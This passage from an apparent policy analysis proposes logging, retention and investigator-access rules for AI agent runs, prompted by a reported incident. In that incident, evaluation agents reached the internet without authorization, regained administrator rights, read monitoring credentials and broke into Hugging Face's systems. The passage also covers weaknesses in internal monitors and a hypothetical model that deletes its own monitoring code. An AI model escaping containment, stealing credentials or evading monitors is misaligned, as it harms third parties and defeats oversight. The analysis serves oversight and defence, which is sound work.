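| New York RAISE Act | No general duty to log agent runs | Critical incidents within 72 hours | Probably much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | No clear duty to log agent runs | Critical incidents, plus annual audits from 2028 | Probably only as far as the audit reaches |

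Companies need records to meet their duty to report incidents, but the law mostly lets developers decide what to record. Without adequate records, a company may never discover an incident, or may report it within 72 hours of discovering it but be unable to explain it.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's remedies go further than these laws in some respects. The company is extending its monitoring of written reasoning and tool calls to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. It is also installing more sensors on the machines and setting a common standard for monitoring logins, networks and administrative systems.

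The new response rules may matter more than the sensors. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds. On June 27, the alert was real and the responders understood much of what the agents were doing, so under these rules they should have paused the run.

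OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged security staff more than a day before the breach. The first Hugging Face server disclosed its files at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have come by early on July 10. If staff had then stopped the run, they would probably have protected Hugging Face. But agents had reached the internet just after midnight on July 8, so they could still have had more than two days of unauthorized access before anyone was paged.

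It is easier to detect an attack after studying it, and OpenAI says hindsight helped it recognize this kind of behavior when reviewing past runs. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the monitors produce. If they wrongly flagged 0.1% of 50,000 runs as serious, staff would be paged 50 times and have half an hour to clear each alert. Tired staff might start clearing alerts too quickly.

METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research have since spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. An earlier METR exercise at Anthropic also found several. The monitors can still be useful, but these findings weaken the case for relying on live alerts instead of a complete record that people can search later.

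OpenAI's plan is mostly about detecting and stopping misbehavior. It does not specify how long the company will keep transcripts, whether it will record the time of every action, or what outside investigators will be able to see. A legal minimum would add most on these points.

### What it would cost

Storing the text is cheap. A token is about four characters of English, or roughly 4 bytes, so 10,000 runs of 5 million tokens each take up

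10,000 × 5,000,000 × 4 bytes = 200 billion bytes, or 200 GB.

At a typical cloud storage price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, that costs $4 a month. Even if all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched were that long, which is very unlikely, one copy would be about 9.6 million GB and cost roughly $2.3 million a year. A leading laboratory can afford that, though it would be a lot for a small company. Anthropic already had those transcripts, including ones from training, so keeping records on this scale is evidently practical.

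Saving the full context at every model call can make logs much larger, because each call repeats much of the agent's earlier text. If a run makes 1,000 calls with an average of 500,000 tokens of context, this method stores 500 million tokens instead of 5 million, and the 200 GB becomes 20,000 GB. The harness should save each piece of text once and record which pieces went into each call.

Network and operating-system logs can be larger than the transcripts. Developers could keep summaries of each connection's time, destination and amount of data, and delete the full contents sooner unless there is an alert. Issuing a separate credential for each run takes some engineering work, but software can create and cancel credentials automatically. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research runs within about a day of finding the repository compromised.

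Reading logs costs much more than storing them. The analysis by Wijk and colleagues cost about $300 in model credits per transcript, so requiring that depth for every run would be unreasonable. A rule can require developers to keep all logs and run a cheap first search, and require in-depth analysis only of what the search finds.

### Privacy, trade secrets and a tempting target

For products, privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because customers give agents their emails, medical questions and source code. The privacy objection is much weaker for most evaluations, which use invented tasks. Product developers could keep the IDs, times, tool names and alerts, and delete the customer's text on the usual schedule unless an alert requires them to preserve it. Investigators would then know less about incidents that nobody noticed quickly, but storing every customer's conversations for years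 would sacrifice a lot of privacy for that information.

Evaluation logs can contain other people's data if an agent breaks into their systems. In July, the agents' transcripts contained material from Hugging Face's private systems. Developers should separate such material from the rest of the record, restrict access to it and tell the victim they have it.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. A transcript from an unreleased model reveals what the model can do, and competitors could train their own models on its reasoning. But developers can be required to keep transcripts without having to publish them. SB 53 already allows companies to redact published safety documents, provided they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the original text for five years. A similar rule could apply to transcripts.

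The most serious objection is that a complete archive would be dangerous if anyone unauthorized read it. It would hold working attack methods and stolen passwords, which both outside intruders and AI agents might want. On July 19, agents regained administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left in readable storage. A searchable archive of successful attacks would be far more useful to them. OpenAI reports that agents also read the credentials that sensors use to connect to its security monitoring tool that day.

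METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. In practice, this means putting the archive on a separate network, with different administrators and keys from the research systems. AI models that analyze the records should get only the files they need and no internet connection.

Developers can also remove live passwords from logs and still trace them by replacing each one with a keyed fingerprint, a hash calculated from the password and a secret key stored elsewhere. The same password always gives the same fingerprint, so investigators can follow it from one agent to the next. Someone who steals the archive but not the key cannot recover the password or test guesses. Two companies that agree on a key could compare stolen passwords without showing them to each other. Such a comparison would have been enough to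 make the match that connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion.

These measures reduce the danger but do not remove it. However, a company without an archive still has the agents and whatever they leave behind, and it knows less about both.

### Recommended retention periods

The retention periods below are recommendations, not existing law, and are based on how long companies took to discover past incidents. The earliest known file that agents wrote to OpenAI's package repository dates from April 20, 91 days before the company realized that its agents might be behind the Hugging Face intrusion. A 90-day retention limit would have deleted this evidence one day before that realization. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so the six-month minimum that the EU sets for high-risk systems would also have been too short.

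| Record | Recommended period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking evaluations, and unreleased models with tools | Two years | Intruders can stay hidden for over a year, as in the SolarWinds campaign |
| Other training and evaluation runs with tools | One year | Covers the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Customers' runs: IDs, times, tool names and alerts | One year | Shows which runs an incident involved without storing the text |
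| Full contents of network traffic | 30 days, then summaries for as long as the run's record | Size and privacy |
| Alerts and decisions | Five years | Matches the EU code's period for incident information |
| Anything preserved after an alert | Until the investigation ends, and at least five years | Investigators may need to check findings again |

Developers should also have to stop routine deletion and preserve evidence when a monitor or an employee reports any behavior that triggers escalation under OpenAI's new rules, such as an attempt to get around a boundary. They should have to do the same when a possible victim makes a credible complaint. The duty should begin before anyone has decided whether the report or complaint is serious, because the sandbox may be gone by the time they decide.

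The preserved files should cover the run that raised the alert, its parent run, other runs that used the same shared services, and the services themselves. Within a day, the developer should give an outside organization the hashes of these files. The developer should also keep the exact checkpoint and a working copy of the test environment.

If people are at risk, staff should stop the agent first. Otherwise, they should freeze a machine and copy its disk and memory before shutting it down. OpenAI's response included terminating containers that agents had created and reimaging compromised machines (wiping them and reinstalling the software). Both are sensible ways to remove an intruder, but OpenAI's report does not say whether staff copied the disks and memory first.

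### Access for outside investigators

If only the developer can read the records, the public has to rely on the developer's account. On July 28, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For especially thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. The next day, METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI, which had much narrower terms.

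| What METR asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts after three visits, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers, but OpenAI's investigation process was out of scope |
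| Searches of training data with AI classifiers | None; the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |
| Ablation tests | None |

Readers on the forum LessWrong criticized Wijk and colleagues' report because the team had no access to the main model and ran no ablation tests. The criticism is fair, though meeting some of these requests would take far longer than six days. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and accepts that a narrower one can establish the basic facts sooner.

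Access to the model is important because the same action can call for very different remedies, depending on why the model took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code used to monitor it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter. Investigators need the model itself to test these explanations, so the developer has to keep it and let them use it.

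The terms of access for outside evaluators have begun to improve. Under the older arrangement, METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report when they reviewed part of it in October, and Anthropic could redact their review or block its publication, though it did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). That month, Anthropic also agreed to give METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Apollo Research wants outside evaluators generally to have this level of access. So far, it depends on each company's consent, which a company could withdraw just when an investigation became embarrassing.

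A legal right of access for serious incidents would therefore be better. It should go to a public authority or to investigators it approves. It should cover all five items in the table, but ablation tests only where the simpler evidence leaves the cause unclear. Investigators should also be able to question the staff who handled alerts, which the outside investigators in the July case had no mandate to do. Developers could ask investigators to leave passwords, attack methods and real trade secrets out of a report, but they should not be able to veto it. The authority should settle disputes over redactions.

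Giving investigators copies of the records gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators should normally work on the developer's premises or on a locked-down system that the authority controls, and take away only what they need for their report.

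Victims also need access, and they need it sooner. Hugging Face had to decode what the agents had sent, while OpenAI held transcripts in which the agents planned the intrusion. A developer should have to give victims the relevant times, commands, addresses and stolen credentials within 72 hours of learning that its agents entered their systems, even if its own investigation has barely started.
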